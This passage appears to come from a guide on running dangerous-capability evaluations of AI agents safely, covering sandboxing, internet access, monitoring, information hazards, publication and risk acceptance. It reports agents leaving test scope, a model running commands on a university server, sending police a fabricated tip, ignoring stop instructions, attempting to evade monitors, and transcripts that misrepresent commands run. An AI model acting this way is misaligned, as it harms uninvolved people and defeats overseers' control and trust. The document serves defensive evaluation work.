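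The models answered most of the questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use, so refusals probably distort these scores less than they would in a test of openly harmful requests. However, a correct answer about a general process doesn't show that the model could solve the particular problems of a dangerous one, or that a beginner could follow the answer in a laboratory.

### Building up to the full test

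For the 2,000-run test, a build-up could look like this:

| Stage | Model | Runs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An older model with its filters on | 40, one per challenge | One hour each |
| 2 | The new model with its filters on | 40 | One hour each |
| 3 | The new model with its filters off | 40 | One hour each, one at a time, with a person watching |
| 4 | The same | 400 | Up to a day each, 10 at a time |
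| 5 | The same | 1,600 | Up to a day each, 100 at a time |

Running the older model mainly tests the set-up. It may reveal a broken challenge, a faulty log or an open connection, using a model too weak to do much harm. The older model's good behaviour is little evidence of how the new one will behave, so the team still has to run the later stages even if the early ones go well. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, recommends a similar progression for deploying AI agents, in which organisations increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

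Stage 3 takes about a week of a person's working time. If agents try to leave the test's scope in 8.2% of runs, the rate AISI saw, 40 runs give a 97% chance of seeing at least one attempt. At a rate of 1%, the chance is only 33%. One-hour runs will probably reveal less than day-long ones, and testing one agent at a time can't show what a group would do. The team therefore lengthens the runs before increasing the number of agents to 100.

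None of the first three stages gives a usable score. The best-practice list in *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a helpful-only model, extra training, good tools and no filters, but the first two stages keep the filters on. Short runs also understate ability, since AISI found that raising an agent's compute limit changes the measured capability. The score has to come from stages 4 and 5, and the earlier stages only help the team decide whether to run them.

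### Cooperative prompts before adversarial ones

Mckernon and Shovelain recommend a similar build-up in prompting, starting with prompts that ask the model to cooperate. They compare this to testing restraints for prisoners, which is safer to do first with a volunteer who isn't trying to kill the tester. To find out whether a model can escape from a sandbox, testers can ask it to try to escape while staying friendly. A prompt that makes the model hostile would greatly increase the risk and, they argue, produce much of the same data. Testers should use hostile prompts only after they have learned all they can from cooperative ones, or if they are extremely confident in the containment. Even then, they should reduce the model's cooperation gradually.

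A cooperative model may not show what an uncooperative one would do, an objection that *Improving the safety of AI evals* partly concedes. A well-meaning model might not try to escape or deceive anyone, and a weak one might not try unless prompted to be hostile. The paper replies that testers can give a model the goal of escaping without giving it harmful plans for afterwards. Mckernon and Shovelain also acknowledge that prompting a model to behave well can have the opposite effect.

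Their reply works for tests of whether the sandbox can contain the model. For example, Anthropic now wants the model to try to escape before an evaluation, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. If the model reports a way out, the team has learned about a real weakness. If it reports none, the evidence is weaker, because the model may have given up too soon or hidden what it found.

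The reply works less well for monitoring, because a cooperative model makes no effort to hide. But a team may not need a hostile model to test a monitor either. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable monitoring. Testing a monitor on recordings like these gives no agent a chance to cause new harm, but it covers only the kinds of evasion that somebody has already seen or imagined.

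Cooperative tests also can't measure inclination. If a model escapes when asked, the team learns that it can escape but not whether it would try without being asked.

### Isolating the test

Before choosing a sandbox, the team can find out how good the model is at breaking out of one. In March 2026 AISI introduced a benchmark for measuring this safely. A model that scores well needs stronger barriers.

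Sandboxes need continual testing. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's sandboxes to reach something off limits. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October.

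Strengthening a barrier has little effect on the measurement if it doesn't change what the agent can legitimately use. For example, moving an agent to better-isolated servers doesn't change the challenge. Cutting off internet access makes the test less realistic, because an attacker would have it.

### Should the agents have the internet?

The case for internet access is that it makes the test more like a real attack. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave its agents access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. Attackers look up manuals, download software and read about newly discovered flaws. An agent without internet access might fail only because it lacks a program that an attacker could easily download, and the developer might then release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

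The case against live internet access is that it exposes people who never agreed to take part. The danger extends beyond cyber tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes cases that Anthropic found when it extended its review to other evaluations. In one, a model using a scientific tool on a university's website met an error and ended up running commands on the university's server. In another, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, which was flagged as spam and not forwarded. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also ended some public evaluations and moved others offline.

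Before choosing, the team should separate what the agents need to read or download from what they need to do to other people's systems. A recorded internet, a stored copy of selected pages and software inside the sandbox, can cover the reading and downloading. It would probably have been enough for AISI's comparison of two simulated networks, where the institute expected agents to use the connection to download tools. A recording is also better for measurement than the live internet, because every model gets the same pages and the team can remove any that give away the answers.

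The recording will lack some pages, but the team can estimate how much this matters by logging requests for them. Suppose the model solves 16 of the 40 challenges, and on three of the others the agents ask for missing pages. The score is 40%, but it could be as high as 47.5% if those pages would have led to solutions. The developer's threshold of 45% is between these scores, so the team should add the pages and repeat those three challenges. If the model had solved only 10, the missing pages could have raised the score to no more than 32.5%, and the team could have left them out. This method misses information that an agent would have come across on the live internet without knowing to ask for it.

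When a test requires an agent to act on other people or systems, the team can simulate them. AISI did this before the release of GPT-6 Astra to measure how often the model attacked software outside its scope. Staff can play the targets of a phishing message, although people who expect a trick may be harder to fool than strangers. A recording can't show whether a model could find a vulnerable company today, or whether a busy stranger would accept its code. If the team could answer a question only by testing the model on real strangers, it should usually leave the question unanswered and assume in its release decision that the model has the ability. If it makes an exception, it should send the plan for special review.

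### Monitoring the runs

Monitoring comes after isolation because it usually acts on something that has already begun. Anthropic has reduced this delay with a classifier, an automated program that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the suspicious action before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

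A monitor that ends runs can distort the score. If it wrongly flags one action in 10,000, a run of 200 actions has a 2% chance of ending early by mistake, while a run of 1,800 actions, about as long as the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, has a 16% chance. Hard challenges tend to take more actions, so the monitor would interrupt the model most often on the challenges where success would be most alarming.

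The team can instead have the monitor pause the run until a person decides whether to continue it. If all 2,000 runs were that long, there would be about 360 false alarms over 20 days, or 18 a day, which a staffed control room could handle. If the monitor has to end runs rather than pause them, the team should mark any run ended by a false alarm as invalid and repeat it.

The monitor also needs testing. The Tribune reports that Anthropic tried its detection and blocking tools on the cases it had found, and that the tools blocked all of them. This suggests the tools would stop the same cases if they recurred, but it is weaker evidence about new cases, because engineers can build a tool to catch the cases they already know. The team should also test the monitor on harmless attempts devised by someone who did not build it.

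### Instructions as the last control

Instructions take almost no effort to add, and Anthropic's replays suggest that a clear sentence about scope can prevent serious harm. They belong last in the order because a model may ignore them. In another case Anthropic found, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it.

With a list of permitted targets, the test can also no longer show whether the model would have respected a boundary that nobody had mentioned. This matters little in the invented cyber test, because the developer wants to know how well the model attacks. To learn how the model behaves without clear limits, the developer needs a separate test with simulated targets.

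### What three organisations now do or advise

Anthropic says it also follows its practices for outside testers in its own evaluations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in August, made three changes with support from the NCSC, and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, gives general advice to organisations that test AI models and agents for cyber work. The table compares Anthropic's practices with AISI's three changes and ASD's main advice.

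| Question | Anthropic, August 2026 | AISI, October 2026 | ASD, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default, apart from the connection to the model; exceptions depend on reliably detecting and halting runs that leave their scope | Tighter controls | Work out how agents could misuse network access, and limit their permissions |
| Checks before the run | Verify the configuration every time; have the model look for ways out under close supervision | Reassess the design of test environments | Test the emergency shutdown; make sure that operators can isolate systems |
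| Solvable tasks | Confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle | No separate item; reassess the design of evaluations | Not among the key actions |
| Stated scope | List targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, as instructions | No separate item | Do not rely solely on prompts |
| Live monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic; alert a person and end any run that leaves its scope | Monitor evaluations in real time | Plan for monitoring and human oversight |
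| Independence of controls | Use several layers of defence | No separate item | Do not rely solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards |

All three organisations favour restricting connections to the outside. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes voluntary practices from US agencies that do the same. Anthropic gives the most detailed reasons. Cyber tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them thousands of times, so even rare misbehaviour is likely to occur. A solvable challenge gives the agent less reason to look elsewhere. A check before each evaluation catches an environment that differs from its description, and a live monitor provides a backup in case the check misses something.

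ASD's guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests, and it includes advice on what to do when a control fails. It recommends short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. In the invented test, the key to the model lasts all 20 days, so a thief who got it on the first day could use it until somebody noticed. A key that expired every night would limit the theft to one day without affecting the score. ASD also recommends rehearsing the shutdown, which is similar to the night drill in row 6.

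Anthropic's practices are the best starting point for a test plan because an engineer could check most of them right away. A team should add ASD's points about keys and shutdown. All this advice is weakest on how to keep layers of protection independent of each other. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment, and now wants several, but several layers can still depend on the same assumption.

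### Two controls that count as one

SC Media's commentary on testing contracts notes that the usual controls, such as a target list and stop conditions, depend on the environment behaving as both parties expect. Its example is a test that OpenAI ran with Irregular. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, and it attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

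This test's two apparent controls, a closed environment and a prompt about the internet, both depended on the environment being closed, because whoever wrote the prompt assumed it was. When that assumption proved wrong, both controls failed. An instruction not to use the internet would have applied whether or not the connection was open, which is another reason to follow Anthropic's advice on wording prompts.

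The same problem can change the rating of row 1. The team started with a 5% chance of an open route and cut it to 0.5% by adding a network check that catches nine faults in ten. Suppose it now adds a second firewall, run by the company that rents out the servers, which fails to block an open route one time in 20. If the two controls fail independently, the chance of an open route falls to 0.5% × 5% = 0.025%.

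However, the engineers who do the check and the company that runs the second firewall may both work from the contractor's list of test machines. If the list omits a machine, nobody checks it and the second firewall doesn't cover it. If every fault that the check misses is on an unlisted machine, the second firewall adds no protection and the chance stays at 0.5%. Even if only a fifth of the missed faults are on unlisted machines, the chance is 0.5% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12%, nearly five times what it would be if the check and the firewall failed independently.

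Row 2, where an agent has orders to attack but no working target, can be rated the same way. AISI measured its 8.2% rate under deliberately permissive conditions, and the team has to guess how much of such a rate comes from tasks that agents can't complete. Suppose that 8 of the 40 challenges are impossible, and that agents with an open route misuse it in 20% of runs on those challenges and 5% of runs on the others. Each group then has 80 affected runs, which together make up 8% of all runs, close to AISI's rate. If a person then solves every challenge on the final set-up, a 1 in 20 chance remains that one challenge is still impossible. The chance that an impossible challenge leads to harm outside the test falls from 5% to 5% × 5% = 0.25%.

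The table uses the same pessimistic assumptions about severity as before.

| Row and controls | Chance of at least Critical harm | Chance of Catastrophic harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, no controls | 5% | 1.4% | High |
| Row 1, network check and second firewall that fail independently | 0.025% | 0.007% | Medium |
| Row 1, the same controls, with every missed fault due to the shared list | 0.5% | 0.14% | High |
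| Row 2, no controls | 5% | 0.7% | High |
| Row 2, a person solves every challenge | 0.25% | 0.005% | Medium |

Row 2 improves without any change to the network, because solving a challenge doesn't depend on the list of machines. But this control doesn't help with the 80 affected runs on challenges that were solvable all along, so it can't replace the second firewall. The team also shouldn't add the two rows' probabilities, because some events fall under both rows.

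To justify the Medium rating for row 1, the team needs a second list that doesn't come from the contractor. The company that rents out the servers could make one from its own records of which machines are running. If the two lists differ, the team has found either a clerical error or an unprotected machine. A third firewall built from the contractor's list would cost more and still leave any machine missing from that list unprotected.

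These ratings still don't cover the self-copying program. The team should give it its own row, marked "no known limit" because nobody can say how much harm it could do, and go through the order of controls again. The team could drop any challenge that an agent might reasonably solve by writing such a program. The test would then not measure that ability, so the developer would have to choose its safeguards as if the model had it. An agent might still write one for a different challenge, so the team would also need either to move the model into the same room as the test machines and disconnect that room from outside networks, or to send the plan for special review.

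## Handling the dangerous knowledge and models a test produces

Even if none of the 2,000 runs reaches a stranger's computer, the test will leave the developer and its contractor with material that could help somebody attack one. Row 4 of the register covers the transcripts that contain working attack code. Other tests produce question sets with answers, models that engineers have trained to be dangerous, or people with new skills.

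For each item, the team should ask who would gain from it and how much it would add to what they can already get. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio for measuring the uplift a person gets from a model:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance with conventional tools alone

A team can apply the same ratio to a leaked document. If the document raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 15%, U is 1.5. If the attacker had no chance before, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the case needs the closest scrutiny. The ratio can mislead when the starting chance is tiny. An increase from one in a million to five in a million gives a U of 5, but it matters far less than an increase from 30% to 60%, which gives a U of 2. The team should record the chances before and after the leak as well as the ratio.

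| What remains | Who would gain most | What it adds to what they already have |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that got past a model's refusals | Unskilled people who can use the same model | A lot until the developer fixes the weakness, then little |
| Model outputs, such as attack code | People who can run code but not write it | Little if users have already fixed the flaw, a lot if its maker doesn't know about it |
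| Question sets with answers | Anyone training a model | Little if the answers are in textbooks, more if they come from experts' unpublished experience |
| Methods for drawing out a capability | Skilled people with access to a strong model | Often something that also works on the next model |
| Specially trained models | Anyone who gets a copy | The gap between this model and the best one they could already use |
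| People who have learned something | Those people, and anyone who hires or pressures them | Little if an ordinary course teaches the same skill |

### Information hazards

An information hazard is true information whose spread can enable harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. The harm can come from detailed data, such as the genome of a dangerous virus, or from a general idea with no details. It can also come from attention, when somebody points out which of many public facts are useful. Test teams can easily overlook attention hazards, because a report may contain nothing new and still show attackers what worries the experts.

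A reviewer often needs the knowledge that makes a test's output dangerous in order to judge how hazardous it is. An engineer who has never studied virology can't tell whether a transcript repeats a textbook or supplies a step that most people get wrong. A virologist can, but may underrate the step because every colleague knows it. Adding reviewers also means that more people read the material. The team can limit this exposure by choosing reviewers who already have the knowledge and showing each of them single items instead of the whole collection.

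### WMDP: asking about safer neighbours

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a public test of whether a model knows things that would help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Direct questions would have put the dangerous knowledge into the test, so the multiple-choice questions instead cover subjects an attacker would have to learn first, subjects closely related to the dangerous knowledge, and individual parts of it. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000. Scale Labs lists 3,668 questions for a later version.

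Li and colleagues immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question. A second reviewer adds little protection if both have the same blind spots, as with the two network controls that relied on one list.

Li and colleagues withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from their public test and kept them as a private set. They tested two models on both sets, before and after applying unlearning, a technique meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Each model scored about the same on both sets, so the safer public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones. The comparison covers only two models and one subject, but the researchers could not have made it if they had deleted the sensitive questions.

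Publishing the set gave defenders a useful tool. Unlearning cut one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. It also removed some introductory knowledge of virology and computer security that honest students need. Li and colleagues thought the public questions were unlikely to add much risk. That seems right for a person reading them, but developers can also train a model on them, and OpenAI did so the following year.

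### OpenAI's deliberately dangerous model

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone would be able to download and train further. OpenAI wouldn't be able to recall the model or add a filter to other people's copies, so it wanted to know beforehand what an attacker could turn the model into.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the version of an open-weight model that a well-funded attacker might build. The researchers assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyber attacks. Their biology training data included WMDP questions, but most of the improvement came from removing refusals and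 letting the model browse the web.

A thief would have gained more from this model than from the one OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI kept this model's weights private and published only an outline of the training, reasoning that the outline would help attackers less than openness would help everyone else.

The risk was probably worth taking because the release would be irreversible. The tuned model generally scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, it matched or slightly outperformed other downloadable models. No version got through a simulated network without hints. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. After the release, stealing the tuned model would still have saved an attacker money and effort, but theft would no longer have been the only way to get such a model.

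If the tuned model had scored far above o3, OpenAI could have cancelled the release, and the tuned weights would then have been uniquely dangerous. People might also have been tempted to keep them because they would have been the most interesting to study. A team should therefore decide before training begins who will delete the model and when.

Wallace and colleagues underestimated what attackers could already do with rival models because they didn't give those models the same extra training. They caution against considering only how much capability each release adds. If each new open-weight model were 5% more capable than the last on some scale, no single release would look alarming, but 15 of them would double the capability.

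### Teaching laboratory skills to 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that left participants with skills. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together represent how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

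The researchers reduced the danger mainly by choosing safer materials. They used cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that doesn't cause disease. They also kept the tasks biologically disconnected, so nobody carried one product through the whole process. An ethics board approved the trial, and participants completed safety training before they entered the laboratory. Staff gave no technical advice because the researchers wanted to see what novices could do alone. Participants could use the models only during sessions, on study devices that logged what they did.

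These precautions made the trial less realistic. Participants never had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, so success in the trial doesn't show that they could carry out the real task.

By the end, 95 people had passed the cell-culture task, 53 of them with AI models and 42 without. Many biology students learn that skill anyway. Nine people completed the three core tasks, four with models and five without. The added danger from the participants' new skills therefore seems small.

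The trial produced useful but limited information. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That is evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on novices, but developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the success rate better. When a test teaches risky skills, a good pilot also reduces the chance of training many people and learning little.

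An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models. The Air Force's ban on reviewers with a vested interest would probably have excluded at least the Forum.

### One publication decision

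Suppose the model in the invented cyber test solved 10 of the 40 challenges with the contractor's usual software. An engineer then raised the score to 16 by finding a better way to divide the work among several copies of the model. The transcripts also contain attack code for four flaws in real products whose makers don't know about them. The developer has to decide what to publish.

| Option | Defenders gain | Other testers gain | Attackers gain |
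|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Details of the attacks, at the same moment as the attackers | Everything they need to repeat the test | A method that solves 60% more challenges, and four working attacks |
| Summary with a restricted annex | A public warning, and private details for the makers of the four products | The result for everyone, and the method for approved testers | The knowledge that a better method exists |
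| No release | Nothing | Nothing, so they may go on underestimating their own models | Nothing, until they find the method themselves |

The four flaws are the easiest part to handle. The developer should report them privately to the products' makers and publish nothing about them until users have had time to install a fix.

Deciding whether to publish the method is harder because other testers need it. A rival's model that would score 50% with the better method might score only about 31% with the usual software (50 ÷ 1.6). If the rival used the same 45% threshold, it would then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. But an attacker could also use the method as soon as it was published, perhaps with a different model.

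The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information from biology tests into what developers should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. It puts high-level methods and results in the public tier, unfixed weaknesses in the private tier, and details of how testers enhanced a model in the tier for trusted experts. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted those details published, but there wasn't enough agreement. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the general principle or the number of hours the work took.

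The summary with an annex is the best choice here. The public part would report both scores and mention that the engineer used several copies of the model. The annex would explain the method but leave out the attack code, since readers can repeat the measurement without it. If 30 people receive the annex and each has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The developer should therefore treat secrecy as a temporary delay and set a date to reconsider it. Even a short delay is useful if other people will probably find the method within three months and defenders need six weeks to prepare.

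Other facts could change the decision. If someone has already published the same method, withholding it mostly hurts testers. If the method works well on models anyone can download, no developer can block its use with a filter, so the annex should go to fewer people.

Publishing nothing can also give information away. If developers publish scores only when a model does badly, attackers will learn from a missing score which model to try. A developer can avoid this by committing before the test to publish at least an overall risk level, whatever the result.

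### What a report can disclose safely

Most of what a reader needs to judge a test isn't hazardous. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, and they think the standard could easily cover cyber tests too. A test report should explain which threat the test addresses, how many questions it contains, which model version the testers used and which safeguards were on. It should give the score that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and state whether the testers chose that score beforehand. It should also compare the model's performance with people's and describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

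STREAM also requires an example question with an answer, which is riskier. McCaslin and colleagues show how to black out the sensitive parts, using an invented biology example that hides the pathogen, the modification and the laboratory steps. Readers can still tell a demanding task from a quiz because they can see that the question has four parts, that the hidden steps run to about 600 words, and that the question is of roughly average difficulty for the test.

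STREAM doesn't mark down a developer's report for leaving out a sensitive detail if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has received the detail and supplied a statement about it. In the invented test, the public report could give the number of challenges and runs, the missing filters, both scores and the 45% threshold. The institute would read the annex and confirm that the public description of the method is accurate.

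This arrangement also eases a conflict between the two sets of advice. STREAM calls for detail about how testers drew out a capability, while the Forum would keep much of that detail among trusted experts. But the statement's reliability depends on the institute's independence and how much time it spends reading. STREAM also measures only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it honestly.

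### Keeping, sharing and deleting the material

The team needs to keep some items longer than others. Deleting everything on the last day would be the simplest way to prevent a leak, but it would also destroy the evidence of anything that went wrong. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and would probably never have known about it if it had deleted its transcripts after 90 days. The periods below are illustrative.

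| Material | Who may open it | When to delete or disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the reduced-safeguard model | The test software only | When the last run ends |
| Attack code for unfixed flaws | Two named people who deal with the products' makers | Once the makers have released fixes and someone has checked them |
| Transcripts and network logs | The six people on the access list, and outside investigators | After two years, unless an investigation is open |
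| Description of the better method | Approved testers | At a review every six months, if nobody still needs it |
| A specially trained model, if the test produced one | Named engineers on isolated machines | After the release decision, by a date set before training |

The transcripts contain the attack code, so deleting only the separate code file would not remove it. The team can replace the code in the transcripts with a short description and keep one sealed, unedited copy until the date set for deleting the code. It should also keep the network logs, because METR found that agents' transcripts sometimes misrepresented the commands the agents had run.

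Outsiders who read sensitive test material need separate terms for handling it. In its guidance on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need, under confidentiality agreements and strict data-handling rules. It also recommends that assessors show they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. The guidance sets no retention periods, so the developer and the assessor need to set them in their contract.

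A small project can use a simpler version. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio hold the collection of biology papers used in WMDP's unlearning experiments. They ask applicants to fill out a form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, naming themselves, their institutions and every collaborator who may see the papers, and to agree not to pass the papers on. The papers come from a public medical index, but the collection would save an attacker the work of selecting them. A form like this mostly deters carelessness, since a determined person could lie on it.

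Deletion has to cover backups, laptops and the contractor's copies. To check it, the team can put a unique, harmless phrase in every transcript from the start and search both companies' systems for it after the deletion date. The same search can show whether the transcripts are in the next model's training data. Deleting the weights of a specially trained model isn't enough, because anybody with the original model, the training data and the instructions could make it again.

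### Legal limits

Some material is subject to export controls. Li and colleagues had outside lawyers help them assess WMDP against the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations and Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States. So before anyone opens the transcripts, the developer has to check the nationality of each person on the access list as well as their need to see the material.

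Laws can also conflict with the deletion dates. If an agent brings back a stranger's personal data, privacy law may require the developer to delete it, while an investigator may require the developer to keep it as evidence. The team should ask its lawyers in advance who would decide.

Nuclear weapons are a special case because the US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. A company therefore can't safely write the test questions, mark the answers or decide for itself whether an output is classified. Government staff with security clearances should run these tests on government systems and return only results the company is allowed to hold, such as whether the model crossed an agreed threshold. If a model produces something that may be classified during any other test, the operator should stop the run, avoid copying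 or emailing the output, and call a government contact arranged beforehand.

### Secrecy or outside scrutiny?

People who favour secrecy point out that nobody can take back a publication. In a statement setting up its *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, ARC Evals warned that publishing the full details of its methods could make it easier to develop harmful capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends wider sharing only with high confidence that it will not create a hazard. This caution makes sense because a developer usually can't see who is reading, and a method that seems harmless today may be dangerous with next year's model.

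People who favour scrutiny point out that the tests themselves may be wrong. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, which compares recent model reports with STREAM (2025), notes that developers sometimes test under severe time pressure, and argues that more detailed reports would let more experts help improve the methods. Li and colleagues similarly object that private tests prevent other researchers from studying how to reduce the risk. McCaslin and colleagues also worry about developers' motives, given that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and the drug company Merck obscured data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. A developer allowed to keep its results secret could hide a bad test as well as dangerous information.

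Some experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that its model can't do something. Outsiders have the best chance of finding a mistake in such a claim, and if the claim is true, the test has produced little that would help an attacker. This is a good rule for scores and methods, but less so for the test questions, which can be hazardous even if the model gets them all wrong.

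Restricted review partly addresses both concerns. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep a secure register where researchers file their plans before collecting data, so that auditors can check the methods without making them public. ARC Evals did not let its outside committee overrule its decisions, but did let the committee criticise them publicly. This matters because a reviewer permanently silenced by a confidentiality agreement can't warn anyone.

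The case for secrecy is strongest for specific content, such as working attack code or a missing laboratory step. It is much weaker for the number of questions, the safeguards in use or the threshold, because publishing these would expose many mistakes and tell attackers almost nothing. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold training data and private question sets, and the Forum lists those reasons alongside the safety ones. A developer should state which reason applies to each omission. If the reason is safety, the developer should also name the outside body that has seen the full version.

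## Deciding who accepts the remaining risk and when to stop

The hypothetical cyber test now has a register, controls and rules for its transcripts, but some risk remains, and somebody has to decide whether to run the test anyway. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed despite this residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. In its account of that decision, OpenAI doesn't estimate the risk or name anyone who accepted it.

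### What a valid acceptance contains

The table shows what the developer might sign for the invented test. It assumes that the hosting company's own list of machines matches the contractor's, so the two network controls in row 1 fail independently.

| Part of the record | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Residual risk | There is a 1 in 4,000 chance that agents break into strangers' systems, and a 1 in 14,000 chance that the harm spreads further than we can trace. Both figures rest on engineers' estimates. |
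| People at risk | Anyone with a computer on the internet. None of them has agreed to the test. |
| Expected benefit | The score decides whether the model gets stronger safeguards before release. |
| Alternatives rejected | (1) Add the stronger safeguards without a test. This would block many legitimate security workers. (2) Run 400 attempts instead of 2,000. This would miss challenges that the model rarely solves. |
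| Accepted by | A named executive who does not manage the evaluation team |
| Expires | After 30 days or 2,000 runs, whichever comes first |
| Void if | Anyone changes the model, the tools, the network or the monitoring, or if a stop rule ends the test |
| Not covered | The self-copying program, which outside reviewers must decide on separately |

The record should give the probability of harm as a number, such as "1 in 4,000", because "Medium" covers probabilities that differ by a factor of up to a thousand. It should also describe what would happen and to whom, since the executive can't learn that from the number. It should include the rejected alternatives because an executive who sees only one plan can only say yes or no to it, and will usually say yes if the team has already spent three months preparing.

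The Air Force sends riskier tests to more senior commanders for approval, and a developer can do the same. Its head of evaluations might accept risks rated Low, an executive from outside the team those rated Medium, and the chief executive those rated High. Staff on the night shift should be able to stop a test but not to accept a new risk on the company's behalf. One person should sign the acceptance, even if a committee advises, because several signatories may each assume that another checked the network figures.

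The conditions that void acceptance of the remaining risk have to be specific enough for an engineer to recognise without a meeting. If the condition is "any significant change", people are likely to argue about what counts as significant, and those who want to continue will probably win.

The executive who signs off on a test takes responsibility for the risk but can't consent to it on behalf of the strangers the test could harm. This limits how far its expected benefits can justify running it.

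### Is testing safer than deployment?

The main argument for accepting test risk is that the alternatives are more dangerous. In 2023 Paul Christiano wrote that ARC's test of GPT-4 was much less likely than the model's deployment to lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. He thought training GPT-5 was riskier still. He considered the risk of underestimating how dangerous a model was much larger than the risk of an accident during a test, and thought careful testers could probably make the difference between the two risks extreme. He added that testers would have to actually do the work this required, and that care would matter more with more intelligent models or riskier methods such as fine-tuning.

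The harm to outsiders in 2026 doesn't refute this argument, because no test came near a takeover. But Christiano's comparison didn't cover stolen credentials or deleted accounts, so anyone who uses it to justify a cyber test has to redo it for those harms.

His argument also depended on how ARC ran its test. A researcher could block any of GPT-4's actions, so the model had less freedom in the test than it would have in some customers' hands. In the 2026 tests, the agents often had more freedom than they would have with customers, because they ran without the usual filters and nobody approved each action.

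Deployment may still carry more total risk because it involves far more runs. If a test run is 100 times as dangerous as a customer's run, roughly the gap in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, then 2,000 test runs carry as much risk as 200,000 customer runs, and a popular product could pass that number quickly. The actual break-even number is probably higher, since OpenAI measured the gap on hacking tasks, which most customers never request. Customers with bad intentions would lower it.

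Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, so there was no public deployment for comparison. OpenAI could justify testing the model only by what it would learn about the model's internal use or about later models.

Christiano's point about further training has held up better. OpenAI's agents first built a message board and reached the internet in May, during training runs, several weeks before the evaluation that led to the attack. A developer that guards its evaluations but supervises its training runs loosely is therefore protecting only one of the two stages, and possibly the wrong one.

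A test that can't change the developer's decision is pointless however safe it is, so Christiano's premises, even if they all hold, aren't enough to decide whether to run a particular test. The executive also needs to know how much of the deployment risk the test would remove.

### METR's principle and its committee

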